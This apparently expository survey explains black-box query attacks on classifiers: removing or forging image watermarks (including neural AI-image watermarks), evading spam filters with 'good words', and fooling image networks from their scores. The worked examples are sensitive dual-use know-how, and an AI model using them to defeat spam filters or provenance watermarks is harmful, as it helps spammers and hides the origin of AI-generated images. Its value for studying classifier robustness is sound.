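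In the four-pixel example, suppose the attacker starts with the direction (−1, 0, 0, 0), which darkens only the first pixel. The correlation falls from 12 to the threshold of 6 when that pixel is six levels darker, so the squared distance is 36. Changing the first component has no effect on this distance, because the attacker rescales the direction anyway. Adding 0.001 to the second or fourth component reduces the squared distance to 35.93, and adding 0.001 to the third increases the squared distance to 36.07. The estimated gradient is therefore about (0, −72, +72, −72).

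With a step of 1/72, the new direction is (−1, +1, −1, +1), the secret pattern with its signs reversed. Moving in this direction reaches the boundary after a change of 1.5 levels per pixel, at a squared distance of 9, which is the shortest in any direction. The attacker has found this direction without knowing that the detector uses a pattern.

An attacker can use the same method to forge a watermark, changing an unmarked image just enough for the detector to find one. A forged watermark could make a recorder refuse to copy someone's home video.

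The attack is named after Newton's method, which uses second derivatives as well as the gradient, but the gradient-only version above often works just as well. In *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice*, Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues describe how a laboratory in Siena rebuilt the attack from a written description supplied by its inventors in Vigo. On artificial signals of 2,048 numbers, the gradient-only version always converged in one step. For three of the four watermarking schemes, the final results were almost identical to the original ones. The fourth differed because the inventors had also used second derivatives, and most of the difference disappeared when they left these out.

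### The BOWS contest

Researchers could try such attacks on an unfamiliar detector in the Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest, which ran from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006. The organisers published three marked greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels and put a detector online. Contestants had to remove the watermark from all three images with as little damage as possible. The organisers kept the algorithm secret for the first three months, then made it public.

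The contest measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For an image whose highest brightness is 255, the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels (dB), where MSE is the average squared change per pixel. A higher PSNR means less damage. Changing every pixel by 8 levels gives 30.07 dB, just above the contest's minimum of 30. Each additional 20 dB means the L2 norm of the perturbation is ten times smaller.

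In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) showed how poorly PSNR can match what people see. Shifting one of the images sideways by a single pixel is hard to notice but gives only 19.84 dB. A contestant could turn a black square of 16 by 16 pixels white and still stay above 30 dB.

The watermark was very robust against changes not tailored to it. Westfeld could darken the images to about 1% of their brightness, leaving only four shades of grey, before the detector lost the mark. Random noise removed it only at a standard deviation of about 27 to 37 levels, which ruined the pictures, leaving them at 17 to 20 dB.

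The limit on queries was a bigger obstacle. The organisers at first allowed 40 a day from each internet address, raised the limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March. The contestants therefore had to use fewer queries than a plain sensitivity attack needs.

Of the attacks with a reported count, Earl's in *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information* (2007) used the fewest detector calls. It moves along the decision boundary, so the boundary does not have to be flat, and it uses a model of human vision to choose which changes to test. With slightly over 1,500 calls, it reached about 38, 35 and 36 dB on the three images.

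### Working out the algorithm from its answers

The winners of the first phase used the detector to identify the watermarking algorithm before they attacked the images. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) explain in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* that the winners submitted pictures so badly damaged that no watermark should have survived. If the detector still found one, the damage had missed the part of the image that carried the mark. One such picture had a PSNR of under 4 dB.

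From this they learned that the watermark was in the discrete cosine transform of small blocks, which JPEG files also use. The transform describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. The team erased groups of coefficients and found that the detector used only 12 of the 64. They then damaged the largest of these until the watermark disappeared, and restored as many as they could without bringing it back. On the first image, multiplying four coefficients by 3.55 was enough. The team won with an average of 39.22 dB.

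Craver and colleagues later automated part of this work. Their program adds small amounts of random noise to an image and keeps each addition only if the detector still reports a watermark. For a common type of detector, the images the detector accepts form a cone, and the growing noise moves the image outwards along the cone's surface. Two independent runs move in different directions, and the angle between them gives the cone's width, and therefore the detector's threshold. This took an average of 1,016 queries on a test detector. During the contest, people who knew the usual watermarking methods had needed only dozens of queries to recognise the design.

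### How Westfeld got close to 60 dB

Westfeld won the second phase with a sensitivity attack, though his first attempt failed. He raised and lowered 4,096 coefficients one at a time and found that changing any one of 308 of them removed the watermark, whether he raised or lowered it. A correlation detector would not behave like this. He suspected that the detector's decoding procedure blurred the boundary, much as deliberate randomness would.

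He then looked for the fewest coefficients he could change, by large amounts, to remove the watermark, and found that three were enough for one image. The result had a PSNR of 42.6 dB, but the damage was clearly visible. He next tried adding one coefficient at a time, so that he could change each by less. Before each query, he calculated on his own computer how small the changes had to be to improve the PSNR, and he used the detector only to check whether changes of that size removed the watermark. After about 2,500 queries, the image reached 49 dB.

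After about 100,000 queries per image, the three results were 60.74, 57.05 and 57.29 dB. Roughly 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and the rest differed by at most four levels. Random noise strong enough to remove the watermark from the first image had an L2 norm more than 100 times that of the attack's changes. At 3,000 queries a day, 100,000 queries take about 33 days. Westfeld began this attack after the organisers had published the algorithm, but he believed he could have reached the same quality without it.

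### The blind attack and its missing query limit

The blind Newton attack did about as well as Westfeld's without using any knowledge of the algorithm. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) reports 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB for the three images after a single iteration. The typical change was between 0.3 and 0.4 brightness levels per pixel. The attack worked on the pixels directly, but nearly all of its perturbation ended up in the 12 coefficients the detector used.

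They got these results with a detector on their own computers, not under the contest's conditions. They did not compete because one of them was on the steering committee. To build the detector, they first had to guess the secret key. They suspected that all three images contained the same message under the same key, and tried keys in order with publicly available decoding software. After nine days the program reached key number 7168, which produced the message "BOWS*" from every image. With the key, they could query their detector as many times as they wanted.

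With the contest's detector, the attack would have been slow. One full iteration has to measure the distance to the boundary for each of 262,144 pixels. Even at 20 queries per measurement, that comes to 5.2 million queries per image, or almost three years at 5,000 queries a day. The result shows that an attacker needs to know very little, but it doesn't show that a contestant could have completed the attack in six months.

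A partial attack takes far fewer queries. Comesaña and Pérez-González found that 4,096 components of the gradient were enough to pass 40 dB on all three images, above the winning average in the first phase. At 20 queries each, this takes about 82,000 queries, or 16 days at the highest query limit. An attacker who knew which 12 coefficients mattered could also ignore the other 52 and speed up a full iteration more than fivefold.

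The watermark was also easy to bring back. A reviewer copied the attacked images out of the paper's PDF and sent them to the detector, which found the watermark again. When the authors repeated this, the detector found it in two of the three images. They concluded that the copying had acted as a low-pass filter, which smooths away fine detail, and had weakened the perturbation more than the watermark. When they smoothed the attacked images with a standard filter, the detector found the watermark in all three.

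An attack that minimises the perturbation leaves the image only just across the boundary, so a little processing can push it back. An attacker can guard against this by moving the image further past the boundary, but this lowers the PSNR. Smoothing every image before detection would not be a reliable defence, because the attacker could then query the filter and the detector together and find a perturbation that gets past both.

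### Neural watermarks are easier to remove

Watermarks are now in demand for identifying images made by AI, and neural networks often embed and detect them. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared two neural schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken-Arrows, an older scheme that uses a secret key, in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* They marked 200 photographs at the same strength and set each detector to raise a false alarm on one image in a million. The attacker used a recent label-only attack on classifiers, with up to 2,000 yes-or-no queries per image.

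The neural watermarks were far easier to remove than Broken-Arrows, which required a perturbation with more than five times the L2 norm (nearly 15 dB more distortion) for the attack to succeed on every image. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack is designed for simple boundaries like that of Broken-Arrows. They found that the attacker's first points on that boundary were further from the marked image than those for Videoseal, and their analysis suggests that starting further away slows the rest of the search.

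The limited query budget probably doesn't fully explain the gap, which was even wider when the attacker knew everything about the detector. The attacker could then remove the neural watermarks at close to 60 dB, but had to go down to about 40 dB to remove Broken-Arrows, even with its secret key.

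## How many queries does it take to get past a simple classifier?

A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send it test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Every change to an advertisement makes it less persuasive, so the spammer wants to get past the filter with as few changes as possible. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) turned this into a mathematical problem and asked how many queries the spammer needs. Earlier work on outwitting spam filters had assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely.

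### The cheapest message that gets through

In Lowd and Meek's problem, the attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags as malicious and one that it accepts. They can make membership queries about any input. They also have a cost function, which measures how much worse an input is than the one they would ideally send. A linear cost function multiplies the size of the change in each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In an advertisement, the product's name would have a higher weight than most other words.

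The attacker wants the accepted input with the lowest cost. Lowd and Meek named this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A class of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost accepted input with polynomially many queries. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. The class is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm, within the same query limit, always finds an accepted input that costs at most k times the minimum.

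Some classes of classifier are not learnable in this sense. If a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker starts with the less useful one, they can find the more useful one only by guessing, as with Angluin's hidden string. A filter that flags a message only when it meets every condition on a list is much easier to learn. The attacker takes a flagged message and reverses one yes-or-no feature at a time, and each reversal that gets the message accepted reveals one of the conditions.

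### Measuring a linear filter

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. Suppose a filter measures three numerical features of a message, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃, and flags anything above 10. The attacker knows neither the weights nor the threshold. Their ideal message is (6, 8, 4), which scores 20, and they already have one that the filter accepts, (2, 9, 1), which scores −1. Each one-unit change to the first or second feature carries a penalty of 1, and each one-unit change to the third carries a penalty of 4.

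1. **Find a sign witness.** This is a pair of inputs, one flagged and one accepted, that differ in a single feature. The attacker turns the flagged message into the accepted one, a feature at a time. The filter still flags (2, 8, 4) and (2, 9, 4) but accepts (2, 9, 1). The last two inputs are a sign witness for the third feature, and they show that its weight is positive.
2. **Search to the boundary.** Halving the interval between 1 and 4 shows that the label changes when the third feature is 3.75. The attacker then steps back by one unit, to (2, 9, 2.75). They can call the third weight 1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels.
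3. **Measure the other weights.** From (2, 9, 2.75), the attacker raises the first feature and finds that the label changes at 4. Two units of the first feature therefore do as much as one unit of the third, so its weight is ½. The second feature has to fall by four units, from 9 to 5, so its weight is −¼.
4. **Change the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost.** Ignoring signs, the ratios are ½, ¼ and ¼. The attacker lowers the first feature of the ideal message until the filter accepts it, at (1, 8, 4). The cost is 5.

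Changing only the second or only the third feature would have cost 10. Any mixture would also cost more than changing the first feature alone, because lowering the score by one point costs ½ through the first feature and 1 through either of the others.

The number of queries each line search needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any positive ε, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The method closely resembles the sensitivity attack on watermarks, but Lowd and Meek cite Angluin's work on queries and none of the watermarking papers.

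The attacker in this example has learned the whole filter, up to a scaling factor. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) later used the same method to copy linear models from their labels. Copying the filter would have been much easier if it had returned its score. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, points out that D + 1 scores are enough to solve for a linear function of D features, so this filter would take four queries.

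### When a word is either present or absent

Most features in Lowd and Meek's spam filters were Boolean, recording for example whether a word appears in the message. The line search doesn't work on such features because an attacker cannot raise them gradually until the label changes. Even finding out whether a word matters can be very hard. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

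The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 14, the corresponding filter has three words with those weights, a threshold of 14 and an extra word of weight ½. Adding the extra word changes the label only if the other words add up to exactly 14. Since 5 + 9 = 14, the extra word has a sign witness. If the target and threshold were 13, it would have none. Anyone who could quickly decide whether sign witnesses exist could therefore quickly solve subset-sum problems.

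The attacker can still find a cheap message without knowing which words matter. If every change costs the same, they can start from the accepted message, list its differences from the ideal one, and repeat two moves:

- Undo any single change that turns out to be unnecessary.
- Replace any two changes with one new change, if the filter still accepts the message.

Suppose the ideal message has to lose 6 points to get through, and the attacker's accepted version has four changes, worth 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. One of the 1-point changes is unnecessary, so the attacker undoes it. The attacker then finds a new change worth 5 points and uses it to replace the changes worth 2 and 1. The message now has two changes, worth 8 points in total. The attacker sees none of these values, only whether the filter accepts each version.

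When neither move works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If there were a solution with fewer than half as many changes, its changes would be more than twice as strong on average. Its strongest change could then replace the attacker's two weakest, so the search would not have stopped. Each successful move removes one change, which keeps the number of queries polynomial. Boolean linear classifiers are therefore ACRE 2-learnable when all changes cost the same, although finding which features matter is NP-hard.

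### Tests on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this algorithm on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, labelled by their recipients as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, and the other a maximum entropy filter. Each used almost 290,000 features and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from one of three lists, with each word counting as one change. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

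| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
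| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every combination, the median message needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. The worst needed 50% more, within the theorem's limit of 100%. Shortening the list from 23,000 words to 1,000 cut the number of queries by about 90% and required the attacker to change only a few more words.

These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first sign witness (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). In those runs, no swap of words in the message body changed the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

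### Good words that work on many messages

Hundreds of thousands of queries are a lot for one message, but a spammer can reuse what they learn. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that make any message seem more legitimate. Their simplest query attack starts from a message that the filter only just flags and adds one dictionary word at a time. A word is good if adding it makes the filter accept the message.

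A slower version also ranks the good words. The attacker adds a good word and a "spammy" word to the same message, and the filter's answer shows which outweighs the other. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compare word frequencies in public texts and spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
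| Use the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Find the best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two without an attack, missing 31% less spam, but it was much easier to fool by querying because it gave some words very large weights. The number of queries worth making depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer sending 10 million messages, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter protecting 1,000 accounts.

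Adding good words cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy found. After retraining on correctly labelled messages from the same attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. But a real provider would have to collect those labelled messages while the spam was arriving.

Later researchers tried to make the filters more robust. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes work in which multiple-instance learners, which classify a message by its parts, withstood good words better than ordinary filters did. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes another way to choose the words, a "magic word" attack that uses the gradients of a model the attacker has trained.

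### Classifiers with a convex region

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended these results from linear classifiers to all classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This broader class also includes anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere of normal behaviour.

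Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker's cost is the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes. With three features, the inputs that cost at most C form an octahedron around the ideal input. At each of its six corners, a single feature differs from the ideal input by C. If the classifier flags all six corners, it must flag the whole octahedron, so no accepted input costs C or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an accepted input of cost C. Either way, the attacker can halve the range of possible minimum costs and repeat.

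With D features there are 2D corners, so L rounds of halving take at most 2DL queries. For example, suppose there are 1,000 features, the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000, and the attacker wants to get within 1% of it. Halving the range on a logarithmic scale takes 10 rounds, or at most 20,000 queries.

A refined version halves the search range several times along one direction before it checks the others. Its worst case grows in proportion to L + √L × D, and in the example it needs at most about 16,000 queries. For linear classifiers, it needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's original method. Nelson and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least the larger of D and L queries in the worst case, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000 in this example.

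If the accepted set is convex instead, checking the corners is not enough, because it may cross a face of the octahedron without touching a corner. Nelson and colleagues adapted a method that takes random walks through the accepted set and repeatedly cuts away the part farther from the ideal input. The number of queries grows as D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but for 1,000 features D⁵ is 10¹⁵, which is far too many queries for a real attack.

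The number of queries also depends heavily on the norm. When the flagged set is convex and distance is measured by the L2 norm, the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. A sphere has no corners, so the attacker has to cover its whole surface with queries to rule out an accepted input inside. By Nelson and colleagues' formula, getting within 10% of the minimum distance with 100 features can take about 10³⁷ queries. This is a worst case over all convex sets. A linear classifier is still easy to evade under the L2 norm, because its weights give the shortest way out.

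### Evading without learning

These attacks on convex sets never learn the full shape of the boundary, which can be far harder. *Learning convex bodies is hard* (Goyal and Rademacher, 2009) proves this by starting with an octahedron in many dimensions and adding a shallow pyramid to some of its faces, keeping the whole body convex. In 30 dimensions there are more than a billion faces, and a query above one face reveals nothing about the others. By combining such bodies, the paper shows that even learning a convex set approximately can take exponentially many queries.

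An attacker who starts at the centre of such an octahedron and measures distance by the L1 norm can ignore the pyramids, because the shortest way out is through a corner. In 30 dimensions there are only 60 corners. This is the clearest case in which evading a classifier is easier than learning it, so limits on learning, including the cryptographic ones, do not rule out evasion.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argued that learning is usually easy in practice too. If the defender could efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can collect the classifier's answers and learn it in the same way. But the attacker's copy is accurate only on average, over the kinds of input in the examples. It may be wrong near the message the attacker wants to send, so this result does not guarantee a way past the filter with few queries.

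A defence against one of these aims can make the other easier. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, considers a fraud filter that may answer "review needed" to 30% of ordinary queries. Giving this answer near the boundary stops an attacker who already knows the filter from confirming that a borderline transaction will pass. But it also reveals to someone trying to learn the filter that the boundary is close. In the worst case, learning the filter to within error ε takes on the order of 1/ε queries if the 30% are chosen at random, but only log(1/ε) if they are chosen near the boundary.

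### Why the guarantees stop short of deep networks

All the query bounds for convex sets assume that the attacker can query any combination of feature values. But a spammer has to send an actual email, and there may be no email with the features they want to test. Being able to query any input also helps learners. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) shows that for some classes of function, a learner who can make up inputs learns exponentially faster than one who can ask only about a fixed collection of examples.

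Deep networks raise a more basic problem, because in general neither side of their decision boundary is convex. A network may flag every corner of the octahedron and still accept a small pocket of inputs inside, so checking a limited number of points no longer rules out a better adversarial example. Nelson and colleagues expected no general method to work when a region consists of separate pieces, unless the attacker can exploit the classifier's structure. Even a connected region can have many points where every small change makes the adversarial example worse, and a local search can get stuck at any of them.

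The corner search would also be impractical on images. An ImageNet-sized input has 301,056 corners to check in each round, and each corner changes only one number. A change to one number within its limited range will rarely change the label.

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved, without assuming convexity, a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one who can see the whole model. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, which measures how unpredictable the boundary is before the attacker makes any queries. They used it to prove security guarantees for two classical learning algorithms, but only on two synthetic tasks.

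## How does an attacker use a classifier's confidence scores?

The query bounds for simple classifiers depend on the shape of the decision boundary, and a deep network's boundary has no simple shape. But if the network returns its confidence scores, an attacker can change an input slightly, measure how much a score changes, and work out which direction lowers it. This works for almost any smooth function.

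### Measuring the slope one value at a time

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "cat" score of 0.9100. The attacker raises one pixel value by 0.01, and the score becomes 0.9103. They then lower the same value by 0.01 from its original level and get 0.9097. The score has moved by 0.0006 over a distance of 0.02, so its slope for this pixel value is about 0.03. Mathematicians call this a two-sided finite difference. For input number i, the estimated slope is

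(F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where F is the score, h is the size of the nudge, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i.

Repeating this for every input value gives the whole gradient, and the attacker can then use any white-box method. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, two per value. An attack that takes 100 small steps and measures the gradient at each would need about 30 million queries.

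A smaller nudge h gives a more accurate slope in principle, but it also changes the score less, and rounding can hide the change. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, all three scores in the example become 0.91.

### A few coordinates at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences workable on large images by measuring only part of the gradient at a time. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising a function using only its values.

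The attack minimises ‖x − x₀‖² + c × f(x). The first term is the squared L2 distance between the modified image x and the original x₀, and the constant c weights the second term. In an untargeted attack, f is the logarithm of the original class's score minus the logarithm of the highest other score until the label changes, after which f is zero.

The attack uses logarithms because a well-trained network often gives nearly all its confidence to one class. One test image scored 97% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano". Doubling the piano score to 0.0012% hardly changes the gap between the two scores, but it shrinks the gap between their logarithms by 0.69, which an attacker can easily measure.

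In each round, the attacker picks 128 input numbers at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those numbers. To shrink the search, the attacker looks for a 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust. If that grid is too coarse, the attacker moves on to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and uses more queries on the regions where the perturbation has been changing most. These tend to be near the main object.

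Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose inputs have 268,203 numbers. The untargeted attack fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.20. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack fooled it on all of them, with an average of 0.37. ZOO ran for up to 1,500 rounds per image, or 384,000 queries, fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate one full gradient.

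Turning the bagel into a grand piano was much harder. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed if it did not move to finer grids. On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack. Both fooled a network on every MNIST digit in the untargeted test, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.50 for ZOO and 1.48 for the white-box attack. An attacker could therefore use the scores in place of the gradient, but this took a very large number of queries.

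### Averaging over random directions

Ilyas and colleagues cut the number of queries by changing every pixel at once. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the whole image, then subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the two scores. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, the pattern points at least partly uphill. This technique is a form of natural evolution strategies, or NES. With n random patterns u₁ to uₙ, whose entries come from a normal distribution, the estimated gradient is

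g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. The estimate takes 2n queries, and each pattern counts in proportion to how much it changes the score.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, its score is 0.600, and the true gradient, which the attacker cannot see, is (2, −1). The attacker sets σ to 0.01 and draws two patterns.

| Pattern u | Score with σu added | Score with σu subtracted | Slope along u | Slope × u |
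|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.615 | 0.585 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
| (0.5, −1.5) | 0.625 | 0.575 | 2.5 | (1.25, −3.75) |

The average of the last column is (1.375, −1.5). This is about 21 degrees from the true gradient, but both signs are right. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker uses only the signs. They move every pixel up or down by the same small step, then pull back any pixel that passes the limit.

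With two pixels, the method saves no queries, because four are enough to measure the gradient by finite differences. It saves queries when there are far more pixels than patterns, but the estimate is then very rough. With 50 patterns and an input of 268,203 numbers, the estimate is typically about 89 degrees from the true gradient, or nearly perpendicular to it.

The estimate is still useful because it tends to agree with the true gradient. If σ is small, their inner product is an average of squared slopes, so it cannot be negative. Even slight agreement, spread over hundreds of thousands of pixels, can change the score a lot, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave for the fast gradient sign method.

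When all scores were available, targeted attacks using NES took a median of 11,550 queries. They succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with up to a million queries allowed for each.

### In what sense was this optimal?

Later the same year, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) asked in *Prior Convictions* whether an attacker could estimate the gradient better from the same number of queries. Each finite difference measures the slope along a known direction, which gives one equation for the gradient. Infinitely many gradients fit 100 equations in 268,203 unknowns. In the two-pixel example, the attacker learns from the first pattern only that the slope along (1, 0.5) is 1.5, so the gradient could be (1.5, 0), (0, 3) or the true (2, −1). The least-squares method picks the shortest candidate, here (1.2, 0.6).

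When the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, least squares is statistically the most accurate of the estimates that fit all the measurements. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES gives nearly the same answer when there are far fewer queries than pixels. This is because random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular, and for perpendicular directions of equal length the two methods agree up to a scaling factor.

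However, the explicit bound in the proof is loose. For 100 queries and 300,000 pixel values, it allows the two methods' agreement with the gradient to differ by 1.25 times the gradient's squared length. Least squares can never beat NES by more than the squared length itself, so the bound is uninformative at this size. The theorem is useful only when the number of queries is a much smaller fraction of the number of pixel values.

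The result also concerns estimating a gradient, and an attacker may not need a good estimate. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave the correct sign to a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs to the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. A single step of 0.05 in that direction fooled the network on more than 60% of images.

### Using what is already known about the gradient

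In practice, an attacker does know something about the gradient beforehand. Ilyas and colleagues identified two regularities:

- **Successive steps have similar gradients.** Along the path of an NES attack, the cosine of the angle between one gradient and the next was typically about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. An attacker who starts each estimate from nothing throws this information away.
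- **Nearby pixels have similar gradients.** The attacker can therefore treat a tile of 6 by 6 pixels as one unit, which leaves about 36 times fewer numbers to estimate.

To use both kinds of prior knowledge, which statisticians call "priors", Ilyas and colleagues borrowed a method from bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, an attacker who tries one guess at the gradient learns only how well that guess performs. The attacker measures this by the loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label.

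1. Keep a running guess v at the gradient of the loss, with one value per tile and colour.
2. Draw a random pattern u. Send the image shifted slightly along v + δu, then the image shifted slightly along v − δu, where δ is a small number.
3. Move v towards whichever version gave the higher loss, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image one step along v, and keep v for the next round.

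In each round, the attacker makes two queries and uses the results to correct the guess. NES used 100 queries for each step under the L-infinity limit and then discarded the estimate.

The comparison used Inception v3 and allowed 10,000 queries per image. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, NES failed on 22.2% of images and needed an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded. The bandit method with both priors failed on 4.6% and needed an average of 1,117. The difference between these averages understates the improvement, because the bandit method's average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit method needed an average of 703 queries.

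By itself, carrying the guess from step to step halved the failure rate to 11.6%, and the tiles accounted for the rest of the improvement. With an L2 limit of 5, the failure rates were 34.4% for NES and 15.5% for the bandit method. But on VGG16, another ImageNet network, the bandit method failed more often than NES under the L2 limit, on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%.

### Searching for the signs alone

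Under an L-infinity limit, the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each slope. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, therefore estimated only the signs. Their attack, SignHunter, guesses a plus or a minus for every input number and shifts each number by the full limit in that direction. It then flips all the signs at once, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. After each flip, the attacker queries the classifier once and keeps the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far. Otherwise, they undo it.

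Suppose an image has four pixels and the gradient of the loss is (3, −1, −2, −4). The correct signs are then + − − −.

| Signs sent | What the attacker flipped | Change in loss, in multiples of the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | Nothing (first guess) | −4 | |
| − − − − | All four | +4 | Keep |
| + + − − | First half | +8 | Keep |
| + + + + | Second half | −4 | Undo |
| − + − − | First pixel | +2 | Undo |
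| + − − − | Second pixel | +10 | Keep |
| + − + − | Third pixel | +6 | Undo |
| + − − + | Fourth pixel | +2 | Undo |

The attacker has all the signs after eight queries, or twice the number of pixels. Flipping one pixel at a time would have taken only five, but with blocks most of the gain comes early. In this example, the loss had risen by 8 of a possible 10 after three queries.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that a full search by SignHunter does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, as long as the loss is close enough to linear. A full search would take more than half a million queries for an ImageNet image, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an attack limited to 10,000. In practice, it helps that each SignHunter query is also an attempt to fool the classifier, because every image it sends has a perturbation of the full permitted size. ZOO and NES spend most of their queries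 on tiny perturbations that are unlikely to change the label.

On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the attack fooled an ordinary network on all the test images with an average of 12 queries. It is weaker under an L2 limit because it changes every pixel by the same amount, so it cannot concentrate the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. On ImageNet with an L2 limit of 5, the bandit method needed fewer queries than this attack to reach any success rate above about 35%.

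### Accept or reject one small step

The simplest of these attacks, SimBA, can be written in fewer than 20 lines of code. Guo, Gardner and colleagues presented it in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed set, moves the image a small step along it, and queries the classifier once. If the score for the correct class has fallen, the attacker keeps the step. If not, they try the same step in the opposite direction, and if that fails too, they leave the image as it was and pick another direction.

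The directions in the set are perpendicular to one another, and the attacker never uses one twice, so steps cannot cancel out. After T accepted steps of length ε, the perturbation's L2 norm is exactly √T × ε. With the step length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a norm of 4.

In the basic version, each direction changes one colour of one pixel, while in SimBA-DCT each direction is a smooth wave across the image, taken from the discrete cosine transform. A step one way or the other lowered the score 98% of the time for the smooth waves, compared with 73% for single pixels.

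| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success rate | Average queries | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT, untargeted | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| SimBA, targeted | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT, targeted | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |

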